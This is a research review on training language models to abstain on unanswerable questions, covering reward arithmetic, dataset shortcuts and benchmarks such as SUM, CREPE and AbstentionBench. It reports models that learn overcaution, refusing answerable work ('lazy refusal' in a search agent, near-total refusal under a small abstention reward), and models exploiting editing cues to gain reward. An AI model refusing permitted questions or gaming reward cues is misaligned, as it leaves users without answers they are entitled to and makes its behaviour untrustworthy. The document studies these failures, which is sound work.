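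For example, suppose a phrase appears in 50% of the unanswerable problems and 10% of the answerable ones, a ratio of 5. In 1,000 training problems, it appears in 50 of the 100 unanswerable ones and 90 of the 900 answerable ones. A model that refuses whenever it sees the phrase gains 50 points and loses the 45 it would have earned by solving half of the 90 answerable ones. This holds even if the phrase has nothing to do with missing information. In the invented example with the word "several", the ratio was 18, so refusing at that word would raise the score even of a model that could solve every answerable problem.

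The reward favours detecting missing quantities over relying on a weak cue, because a model that detects them reliably can refuse nearly all the unanswerable problems with almost no loss on the answerable ones. But if the editing that made problems unanswerable leaves a trace that separates the two kinds nearly as well, the model gains little more by learning to check for missing quantities.

On hard problems, the model doesn't need a cue at all. If *c* is 0.1, refusing earns 0.1 and answering earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This changes quickly with the share of unanswerable problems:

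| Unanswerable share | Ratio needed if *c* = 0.9 | Ratio needed if *c* = 0.5 | Ratio needed if *c* = 0.1 | Refusing pays without a cue if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 50 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

At 50%, a model should refuse everything unless it has some evidence that a problem is answerable or is certain to solve it if it is. Even 30% gives it a reason to refuse any problem that it would solve less than 43% of the time. (*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses roughly this share in its own training on SUM, though it also trains the model to explain what is missing.)

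Refusing hard problems is not exactly a surface cue, because *c* depends on the model. To do it well, a model would have to track its own abilities to some extent. But it would be refusing answerable problems only because the developer had mixed in enough unanswerable ones.

The accuracy figures are a weak test of whether this happened, because refusing a problem the model would have got wrong doesn't lower its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's 23% accuracy on OlympiadBench is compatible with any false refusal rate from 0 to 77%. Accuracy should fall only where the model refuses problems it sometimes solves, and the losses should be proportionally larger on hard sets. Shi and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with Qwen2.5-7B losing about 2% of its correct answers on GSM8K, 8% on OlympiadBench and 15% on AMC 2023.

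But the 1.5B model lost about 18% of its correct answers on AMC 2023 while refusing almost no unanswerable maths problems, so it seems unlikely that the losses came from refusing answerable ones. Some of the losses may be noise, since AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and some may come from training on fewer solvable problems. The pattern is consistent with the calculation but doesn't support it much.

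The 50% mix is better evidence that the larger models learned to tell problems apart. Refusing everything would have earned more than answering everything, yet Qwen2.5-7B kept about four fifths of its accuracy while refusing around 95% of the unanswerable questions. It must have been separating answerable maths problems from edited ones, whether by checking what was missing or by detecting traces of the edits.

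### An independent test with answerable questions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested SUM-trained models on AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides maths and includes answerable questions. Their training differed from Shi and colleagues'. They had a stronger model write out its reasoning on 36,480 SUM problems and kept the 23,056 attempts that ended in "I don't know" or "False premise". In another 20.9% of the attempts, the stronger model gave a definite answer, either because it made a mistake or because the problem was still answerable. They added 56,780 solved maths problems, trained models to imitate the whole collection, and finished with ordinary reinforcement finetuning on maths.

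The SUM-trained models did worse on answerable questions than models trained with Li and colleagues' own method, which teaches a model to judge which of two solutions is more trustworthy. At 14 billion parameters, the SUM-trained model answered 76.7% correctly, compared with 85.2% for the model trained with Li and colleagues' method. When the prompt mentioned that the model could abstain, the scores were 68.1% and 84.0%. The gaps were similar at 4 billion parameters.

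Li and colleagues have an interest in their own method doing well, but they also trained a useful neutral comparison, a model that imitated 79,836 examples, all of them answerable maths problems. The SUM-trained model imitated the same number of examples, but with spoiled maths problems replacing under a third of them. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, this change nearly doubled refusals, from 25.2% to 46.2% of all the questions in AbstentionBench.

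Despite these extra refusals, the SUM-trained model still refused unanswerable questions much more often than answerable ones. Li and colleagues' figures for their other models imply that about 47% of the test questions called for abstention. The scoring counts a refusal of an answerable question as an error, so the SUM-trained model can have refused at most about 23% of the answerable questions. It refused 46.2% of all questions, so it must have refused at least about 72% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51.8% for Li and colleagues' method.

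This counts against the idea that SUM training only teaches models to refuse whatever isn't maths, and against Shi and colleagues' view that it harms performance on answerable questions only minimally. The figures pool all kinds of question, including UMWP's, so performance on factual questions alone could be better or worse. The models could also have told the benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions apart by their style.

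Abstention training may do less harm when the training questions resemble the ones a model will face. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training models to refuse unanswerable questions did not hurt their performance on other tasks. The paper's synthetic training data come from trivia questions and web text.

### An agent that stopped searching

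Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied false refusals directly in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, which searches Wikipedia in several steps before answering. In one set of experiments, they made 10%, 20% or 30% of the training questions unanswerable, then tested the agent on ordinary questions that require several facts. The table shows averages over three test sets, and refusal rates for the hardest set, MuSiQue, and the easiest, HotpotQA.

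| Unanswerable share in training | Correct answers | Refusals | Refusals on MuSiQue | Refusals on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 75.1% | 36.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call the result at 30% "lazy refusal", since the agent can refuse in one step but needs many to find an answer. The agent was slightly selective. About a third of its extra refusals replaced answers that would have been correct, compared with the 47% expected from refusing at random. On MuSiQue it did hardly better than random, with 24% of extra refusals replacing correct answers compared with an expected 27%.

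The calculation from Shi and colleagues' reward fits these results fairly well. If the agent earned a point for refusing an unanswerable question, as the set-up implies, and 30% of its training questions were unanswerable, it should refuse any question it has less than a 43% chance of getting right. When trained without unanswerable questions, it got 27% of MuSiQue right, 52% of the second test set and 62% of HotpotQA. When trained with them, it refused 75%, 45% and 37% of the questions in those sets, respectively. The fit is only rough because Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the agent for citing good evidence.

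A search agent can be right to refuse an answerable question. One agent, trained by a different method, was asked for the length of the highways in a Chinese city. The articles it retrieved gave only the highways' density, so it declined to answer.

Training went very differently when the agent first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. After training with 30% unanswerable questions, this agent refused only 1.8% of the test questions. All the test questions had answers, so an ideal agent would also have a low refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as stubborn overconfidence in which the agent ignores unanswerable queries, and they may be right, since it still got over 40% of the questions wrong. Shi and colleagues tested only factual questions that had no answers, so their results don't show whether a model would also refuse factual questions it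 could answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward for refusing any question. A reward of just 0.05 led the agent that hadn't imitated successful searches to refuse 99.9% of the questions, though it could have learned to get nearly half of them right. The training algorithm favours whichever response earns more on average given the agent's current chance of success, and early in training that chance may have been below 5%. Once the agent refuses everything, the algorithm has no successful answers left to reinforce.

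Their own solution sets the refusal reward separately for each question. They first measure *p*, how often an agent trained without abstention gets the question right. The reward starts at 1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>, where a smaller γ encourages more attempts. With γ = 0.2, it is about 0.13 for a question that agent gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. The reward then falls if the agent being trained refuses more than expected in a batch, and rises if it refuses less.

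This raised refusals from 1.2% to 19.2% for the agent that had imitated successful searches, but lowered correct answers only from 55.2% to 52.9%, so most of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 did worse, with 23.9% refusals and 48.8% correct answers.

### Changing the price of an abstention

The same arithmetic helps explain results from ordinary questions where the only problem is that the model may not know the answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer to a medical multiple-choice question, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for choosing "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher when *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2.

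| Abstention reward *r* | Abstaining pays if *p* is below | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. For Granite, always abstaining therefore scores higher than always answering once *r* reaches 0, but for Qwen only once *r* exceeds 0.35. This probably explains why Granite collapsed at 0.3 and Qwen didn't. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

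Models do not always learn the behaviour that is rewarded most. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning did not change this because it can only strengthen responses that the model already gives sometimes. This could also be why Shi and colleagues' 1.5B model learned so little from 10% SUM.

Jha and colleagues avoided the problem by first training Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the maths problems, got 35% right and 26% wrong. Compared with the untrained model, this halved the errors and lowered correct answers by about 11 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached 66% correct and 34% wrong, so the added training step reduced correct answers by 31 points and errors by 8.

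Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the incentive to abstain during training instead of choosing one value of *r*. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and *p* is the share of correct answers among those where it didn't abstain. The method adds 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for abstaining, which encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on the rest. It adds this term after the algorithm has compared the eight attempts. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward itself instead, the higher reward for abstaining on hard questions weakened the signal for rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

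With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method beat a fixed abstention reward of 0 on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets. This isn't convincing evidence of an improvement, because Pan and colleagues trained each model once, and a fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about a third of the time.

The detailed results show why it matters to report false refusals as well as accuracy. On one set of factual questions, a trained Qwen3-8B refused every unanswerable question and scored 100% accuracy, but about a third of its refusals were of questions that had answers. The accuracy figure apparently covers only the questions it answered.

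SUM may have restored an existing ability to recognise unanswerable problems more than it taught a new one. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 factual questions, with no maths problems, and it refused 64% of UMWP's unanswerable problems. About 99% of its refusals on UMWP were correct. Four other training methods using factual questions gave similar results, which suggests that Llama could already recognise many of these problems. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the same model refused none of them after ordinary maths finetuning and 79% with SUM. Refusals by the two instruction-tuned models often levelled off within 50 of the 200 training steps, which is consistent with the models already having the ability.

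### Transfer between factual questions, and from maths to facts

Abstention can transfer poorly even between two sets of factual questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of Google queries. Their score depends on a required level of confidence, τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and an abstention scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. The table gives averages for τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85.

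| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told τ | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning method | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Separate answer checker | +0.043 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

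Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, mostly by making the model answer much less often. On TriviaQA, the trained model scored barely higher than a model that never answers, and the differences between the four versions tested varied from one training run to the next. A separate checker, trained to predict whether the model's answer was right, did better. On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than a model that never answers.

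The automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Correcting the grades on answers that a person had reviewed raised the checker's NQ-Open score to −0.004, so the failure there may be smaller than it looks.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a possible reason for such failures. It finds that training models to refuse on one kind of factual error raised refusals on the other kind to only 28%. In the second kind, the model draws on things it does associate with the subject, and these errors seem to have too little in common for a model to learn a single pattern.

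The best evidence that some gains from maths can carry over to factual questions comes from a different kind of training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on maths alone to state how confident it was in its answers, then tested it on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The model got very few of them right, but its stated confidence matched its results much better than before training, and about as well as that of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

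The trained model also did well on a measure of whether it was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that was equally unsure about everything outside maths could look well calibrated on this test, because it would usually be wrong, but it would score only at chance on that measure. The SelfAware result lacks this kind of check. Unlike SUM's training, this training rewarded the model for predicting its own success, so it could not get the reward by spotting an edited problem.

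Developers can also train on factual questions directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning mix in which about 3% of the tasks teach the model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. The developers chose questions based on an earlier version's responses. A question can teach the model to abstain only if the model's attempts at it include both abstentions and wrong answers, and can teach it to answer only if the attempts include both abstentions and correct answers.

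The model reportedly learned to abstain selectively instead of answering less across the board. It also became more consistent. Before this training, when it reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions on which it had abstained after brief reasoning, compared with 12% after training.

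## Do the gains hold on questions people really ask?

Developers train models to abstain for the benefit of users, whose questions have not been edited to make them unanswerable. A direct test would train a model on synthetic questions, then give it natural ones and measure how often it refuses the unanswerable ones and how often it wrongly refuses the answerable ones. Most available tests fall short of this, including two popular datasets whose questions look natural at first.

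### SelfAware and KUQ

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 2,858 questions for the SelfAware dataset from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts judged each question separately, and the dataset kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. In a sample of 100 of these, about 90 were open questions about science, philosophy, the future or personal preference, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" The rest were maths problems with too many unknowns, which read more like altered textbook exercises than questions people would ask.

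The 2,337 answerable questions come instead from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, three collections of factual questions. Yin and colleagues chose them as the closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions.

KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) is larger than SelfAware but has much the same design. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid workers to write 3,437 questions without definite answers, in six categories such as unsolved problems and hypothetical scenarios. They took 3,447 answerable questions from the same three collections as SelfAware, using the same similarity measure to select them.

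Questions matched by meaning have similar topics but can still differ in style. A factual question usually asks for a name, a date or a number, while an open question is more likely to begin "What would happen if". Kamiński and colleagues' word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 on both KUQ and SelfAware. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still reached 0.89 to 0.91. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) got 0.87 with a similar classifier on a sample of 300 SelfAware questions.

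These scores don't prove that the datasets reward a shortcut, because a phrase such as "in 2050" often points to the real reason a question has no answer. Some questions about the future can be answered, though, such as when Halley's Comet will return. Testing whether a model can distinguish answerable questions about the future from unanswerable ones requires both kinds, and factual quiz questions include few of the answerable kind.

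Agreement between results on SelfAware and KUQ is therefore weak evidence that abstention training transfers. Amayuelas and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on KUQ and tested them on SelfAware, which they treat as a different domain. Training lowered the 13-billion-parameter chat model's equal error rate from 41.9% to 23.2%. This is the error rate at the setting where a model misses unanswerable questions as often as it wrongly flags answerable ones.

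A classifier that used only word frequencies would probably have beaten the trained Llama model, even though the model's transfer looks good. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 has an equal error rate of about 18%, if its scores for the two kinds of question form equally wide bell curves. The comparison is rough, because Kamiński and colleagues used only 600 questions from each dataset and left out two of KUQ's six categories. Still, a result that word counts can match is weak evidence that a model can recognize which questions are answerable.

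*Abstain-R1* and the study that introduced SUM report only the refusal rate on SelfAware, although *Abstain-R1* reports false refusals on two other test sets.

### Real questions from a single forum

CREPE is a collection of Reddit questions, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. It avoids the main problem with SelfAware and KUQ because its sound and flawed questions come from the same forum and from people who wanted an explanation. A model therefore can't tell the two kinds apart by detecting that one came from a quiz.

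Wagner compared CREPE with SelfAware using five models from three families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The CREPE sample had 500 sound questions and 500 with a false premise. For each dataset, Wagner measured how well different signals separated the two kinds of question. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges where results vary by model.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
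| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |
| The model's confidence in the words of its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |

The probes were almost perfect on SelfAware but only moderately good on CREPE. The word-count classifier's score fell by a similar amount, which suggests that much of the probes' high score on SelfAware came from how the dataset was built.

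The probes did learn something more general than SelfAware's style, though. Those trained on SelfAware worked almost as well on CREPE as those trained on CREPE, even though the two datasets have different sources and kinds of unanswerable question. In another test, with the smallest model, a probe trained on SelfAware distinguished questions about invented countries from the same questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.76.

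The reason the questions are unanswerable also changes between the two sets, so the drop from 0.97 to about 0.7 can't be attributed to the shortcut alone. Most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows. Spotting a false premise requires specific knowledge, such as that power plants don't store current or that boards of directors don't run companies from day to day. A cleaner test would compare invented false premises with natural ones.

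CREPE is also hard for people. Yu and colleagues asked workers to identify false premises using web searches, but without the Reddit comments used to label the questions. The workers scored 70.9 on macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for sound and flawed questions. When shown the most upvoted comment, they scored 85.1. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors that workers made without the comments and attributed 43% to disagreements that research could not settle. For example, one person had asked how executives can sit on several boards at once, and it isn't clear whether the question assumes that boards handle daily business. Another 23% of the errors arose because websites contradicted each other, and 11% because CREPE's label was wrong.

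CREPE may still contain some cues. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions alone, and it scored 66.9, compared with 42.9 for always answering that the premise is sound. A similar model given relevant Wikipedia passages did no better (66.3), and they suspect a bias in the questions. But RoBERTa may have detected some of the false premises using facts it learned in pretraining. Wagner's word-count classifier, which had no pretraining, scored 0.59, so the purely verbal cues are probably weak.

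An AUROC of about 0.7 is not much use for deciding which questions to answer. Wagner set a threshold for each model, meant to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the thresholds let through 7% to 9% of the false-premise ones, but they also blocked 73% to 91% of the sound ones.

Wagner's study measures how well existing models can be used to detect unanswerable questions. The study didn't train the models to abstain, so it doesn't show whether such training helps on real questions. Its most relevant finding is that a high score on SelfAware is a poor predictor of performance on CREPE.

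### Telling a model to check the premise

The simplest way to get a model to correct false premises is to instruct it to. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model didn't explicitly challenge any of the false premises. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. It wrongly told one person that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

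Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. Treating each challenge as a yes-or-no prediction, as in the invented example about the word "several", gives an AUROC of 0.585 for Llama and 0.49 for Qwen. The instruction made both models object much more often, but it did not make them much better at distinguishing false premises from sound questions.

Challenging sound questions is a bigger problem with a realistic mix, because most questions are sound. If 250 of 1,000 questions had a false premise, Llama would challenge 185 of those and about 428 of the 750 sound ones. Only 30% of its challenges would be justified, compared with 25% if it picked questions at random.

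Wagner got better results by using a probe to choose which questions came with the instruction. When 35% of the questions included it, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. On the same 1,000 questions, that would be 105 justified and 105 unjustified challenges. The model had some usable information about which premises were false but didn't act on it when told to check.

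A model can be right to challenge a question's premise and still give the wrong correction. An automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. Some of the rest were wrong, but the comparison may also have missed correct ones that were worded differently.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found the same trade-off in a larger study, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, which used more methods and a stronger model. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and several models with around 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Two of these, CREPE and a set of search queries called (QA)², contain natural questions. In almost all settings, the methods that caught more false premises also wrongly corrected more sound questions.

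Wang and colleagues trace the problem to fact-checking. Many of the methods list a question's assumptions and then check each one. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions made from a database of facts, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones. It seems to have treated assumptions it couldn't confirm as false. When a sound question rests on several assumptions, a checker like this has several chances to make a mistake.

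How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be between 7% and 21%. They note that it may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

They then scored each method from 1 to 5 on both kinds of question, weighting false-premise questions at 13% and sound ones at 87%. A method that gains one point on false-premise questions is therefore worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.15 points on sound ones. None of the special methods met this standard, and simply answering the question scored best overall. The weighting is appropriate only if missing a false premise is as bad as making a needless correction. A doctor might reasonably consider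 the miss worse if the false premise is that a patient can safely stop treatment.

The same issue affects abstention training, where a larger share of unanswerable problems rewards refusal more often. The 13% figure counts only questions with false premises, so the share of real questions that are unanswerable for any reason is probably higher. But in many abstention datasets about half the questions are unanswerable, and a model tuned to that mix could refuse too often when most questions are answerable.

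### A broader benchmark

AbstentionBench covers far more kinds of question than SelfAware or CREPE. Kirichenko and colleagues searched the literature for suitable datasets, chose 17 and made three more themselves. Few of the 20 contain questions that people asked because they wanted to know the answer:

| Origin of the unanswerable questions | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People asked them to find something out | (QA)² (search queries), QASPER (researchers' questions about papers) |
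| Someone removed or changed information in an existing question or passage | GSM8K-Abstain, GPQA-Abstain, MMLU-Math-Abstain, UMWP, MediQ, MuSiQue |
| People, programs or language models wrote them for a dataset | SQuAD 2.0, KUQ, FalseQA, CoCoNot, ALCUNA, BBQ, WorldSense, MoralChoice, two sets from BIG-Bench |
| Hard to classify | FreshQA (the answer has changed), SituatedQA (the question doesn't say which country) |

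Even QASPER's questions are not perfectly natural, because its makers recruited specialists in language technology to read a paper's abstract and ask about the rest. But the specialists' mistakes look natural. One asked how many annotators had worked on a dataset that a program had built. Yu and colleagues found false premises like this in a quarter of the 48 unanswerable QASPER questions they examined.

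Some of the constructed datasets contain very obvious traces of editing. To make GSM8K-Abstain, GPQA-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. The problem about the baker's trays would become "How many rolls are there?", which is clearly incomplete. In MediQ, all the information about the patient is similarly removed. Yet the models tested in 2025 almost never abstained on MediQ, so an obvious trace doesn't guarantee that an untrained model will act on it.

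Kirichenko and colleagues left out two datasets that would have been relevant here. They excluded SelfAware because it doesn't label question types, and expected its results to resemble KUQ's. They also excluded a version of Natural Questions because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries could be answered without the passage.

The best-known result from AbstentionBench is that training models to reason lowers abstention by 24% on average. This figure rests on two pairs of models:

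| Model before reasoning training | Average refusal rate | Model after reasoning training | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 | 43% |

The 24% is the average of two drops, 20 and 28 percentage points, which are about 30% and 39% of the original refusal rates. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to the 69% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Reasoning training can reduce abstention, but two pairs of models are too few to show that it usually does.

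These averages are also weak evidence about performance on natural questions, because (QA)² and QASPER are at most a tenth of the datasets. A model could get much worse at the constructed questions and stay the same on the natural ones without changing the overall result.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that on most of the datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were justified. But a language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its prompt included whether abstaining was correct. Although the prompt told the judge to rely mostly on other information, it may still have labeled borderline responses as abstentions when abstaining was correct and as answers when it wasn't. If so, the benchmark would understate unjustified abstentions and overstate justified ones. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

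AbstentionBench tested no models from 2026, and the results for newer models come mostly from constructed questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place, and both let the model abstain.

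With the right answer available, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions. Removing that answer raised their abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. So most of the differences between models reflect how readily each one abstains in general. A refusal rate measured only on the unanswerable version would have been misleading. This test resembles the medical one on which GPT-6 Sol rarely chose "I don't know". Neither test measures how the models treat users' own questions, since users seldom supply a list of possible answers.

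### Questions from peer reviews

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) collected natural questions that reviewers had asked about scientific papers and invited the papers' authors to answer them. These authors highlighted the passages that answered each question or marked it as unanswerable from the final version of the paper. This gave 579 questions about 208 papers, 112 of them unanswerable.

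Questions here can become unanswerable without anyone intending it. For example, a reviewer might ask why the researchers chose a certain setting, and the researchers might explain it in their reply but never add it to the paper. The question is sensible and the paper is relevant, so a model has to read closely to find that the answer is missing. The labels should also be fairly reliable, because few people know a paper better than its authors.

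Reviewers often refer to something they wrote a sentence earlier, so Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question to make sense by itself. They then removed about 30% of the rewritten questions by hand, because the rewriting had introduced errors or the questions didn't really ask for information. The rewriting is unlikely to reveal which questions are unanswerable, since it happened before anyone knew which ones had answers. In this respect PeerQA is safer than datasets in which a model rewrites only the unanswerable questions.

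Baumgärtner and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, telling them to reply "No Answer" if the evidence was insufficient. Mistral 7B and Command-R answered most of the answerable questions but also many of the unanswerable ones. Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models caught more of the unanswerable questions but refused more of the answerable ones. GPT-4o and Command-R struck the best balance, though GPT-4o leaned toward refusing and Command-R toward answering. Command-R would have ranked near the bottom if the test had counted only refusals, and near the top if it had counted only correct answers.

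None of these models had been trained specifically on synthetic unanswerable questions for the experiment. PeerQA would be a good test of such training, but it has only 112 unanswerable questions. If a model refused half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9 percentage points.

### Training on a single problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, come closer to testing how abstention training transfers. They trained models to abstain using one unanswerable maths problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the price drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

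The training uses two copies of the same model. One gets the problem with an instruction to answer if the information allows it and to abstain otherwise. The other gets only the problem. Li and Gu leave the first copy unchanged and adjust the second so that its next-word probabilities move closer to the first copy's. They do this ten times, with 32 attempts at the problem each time, and never tell the model that the problem is unanswerable.

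They tested the results on maths, history and graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Refusal rate | False refusal rate | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 47.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 85.9% | 2.6% | 89.1% |

The improvement is hard to explain as an annotation artifact, because a single problem can't contain a pattern that separates unanswerable training questions from answerable ones. The model also didn't learn to refuse maths problems in general, since it still solved most of them. When Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem with the missing price restored, its refusal rate stayed at about 46%. Training on short unanswerable questions with no maths in them raised the rate to 77% on average.

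The models could most likely already detect missing information, and the training made them act on it. Before training, Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that a price was missing and then made one up. This fits the earlier evidence that SUM restored an ability more than it taught a new one. It also suggests that the shortcut problem depends on how much training a model gets. Ten small updates can change what a model does with information it already has, while training on thousands of edited problems gives it time to learn patterns in how they were edited.

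But all the unanswerable test questions were constructed too, mostly by removing information from complete ones. The models learned to abstain when a problem lacks something it needs, and they were tested on the same skill in other subjects. The experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a false premise in a Reddit question, or whether they would start refusing sensible but loosely worded questions. Everyday questions leave out a lot that the reader can fill in, so a model that has become stricter about missing information might refuse them.

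### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a current language model on synthetic unanswerable questions and report both its refusal rate and its false refusal rate on natural questions. In the closest experiment, small reading-comprehension models trained on AGent's mismatched passages refused more unanswerable Google queries, but the answerable and unanswerable queries came with different amounts of text. Wang and colleagues trained a model to handle false premises and tested it on natural questions, but for CREPE they used training questions from CREPE itself, so the model had not learned any habits from synthetic questions.

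The experiment could use CREPE's existing test set, which has 751 questions with false premises and 2,253 without. If a model corrected half of the false premises and wrongly challenged a tenth of the other questions, the margins of error would be about 3.6 and 1.2 percentage points, small enough to detect a modest effect of training. The main difficulty would be judging the responses, since a good reply to a false premise often corrects it and then answers the question the person should have asked.

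Some of the evidence may already exist. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested their SUM-trained models on AbstentionBench, which includes (QA)² and QASPER, two datasets with both answerable and unanswerable questions. In the pooled results, the models refused many more questions of both kinds. Separate results for these two datasets would give a first indication of whether training on altered maths problems helps with questions people really ask.

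## Do models represent unanswerability as one thing inside?

Abstention training could carry over from one kind of unanswerable question to another if a model computes the same internal signal whenever a question has no justified answer, whether a maths problem lacks a number or nobody knows the fact. Training on edited maths problems could then teach the model to abstain whenever that signal is strong, including on kinds of questions it never trained on. There is less reason to expect this transfer if the model has a separate signal for each reason a question can be unanswerable, or no signal for some of them. Even a single signal wouldn't guarantee transfer, because training might still link abstention to traces left by the editing.

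### How a probe works

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. A probe takes one such list **h**, often the one for the last token of the prompt, and computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **w** gives each activation a weight and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make *p* high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones. The language model itself stays the same. Researchers often call **w** a direction, because moving the activations along it raises the probe's score.

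A probe that does well on new questions from its own dataset may be detecting missing information, or it may be detecting a difference in style between the answerable and unanswerable questions. Researchers therefore test the probe, without retraining it, on a dataset built differently. If it still works, the two datasets probably share a signal, and that signal is less likely to be a quirk of either one.

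### The first evidence for a shared signal

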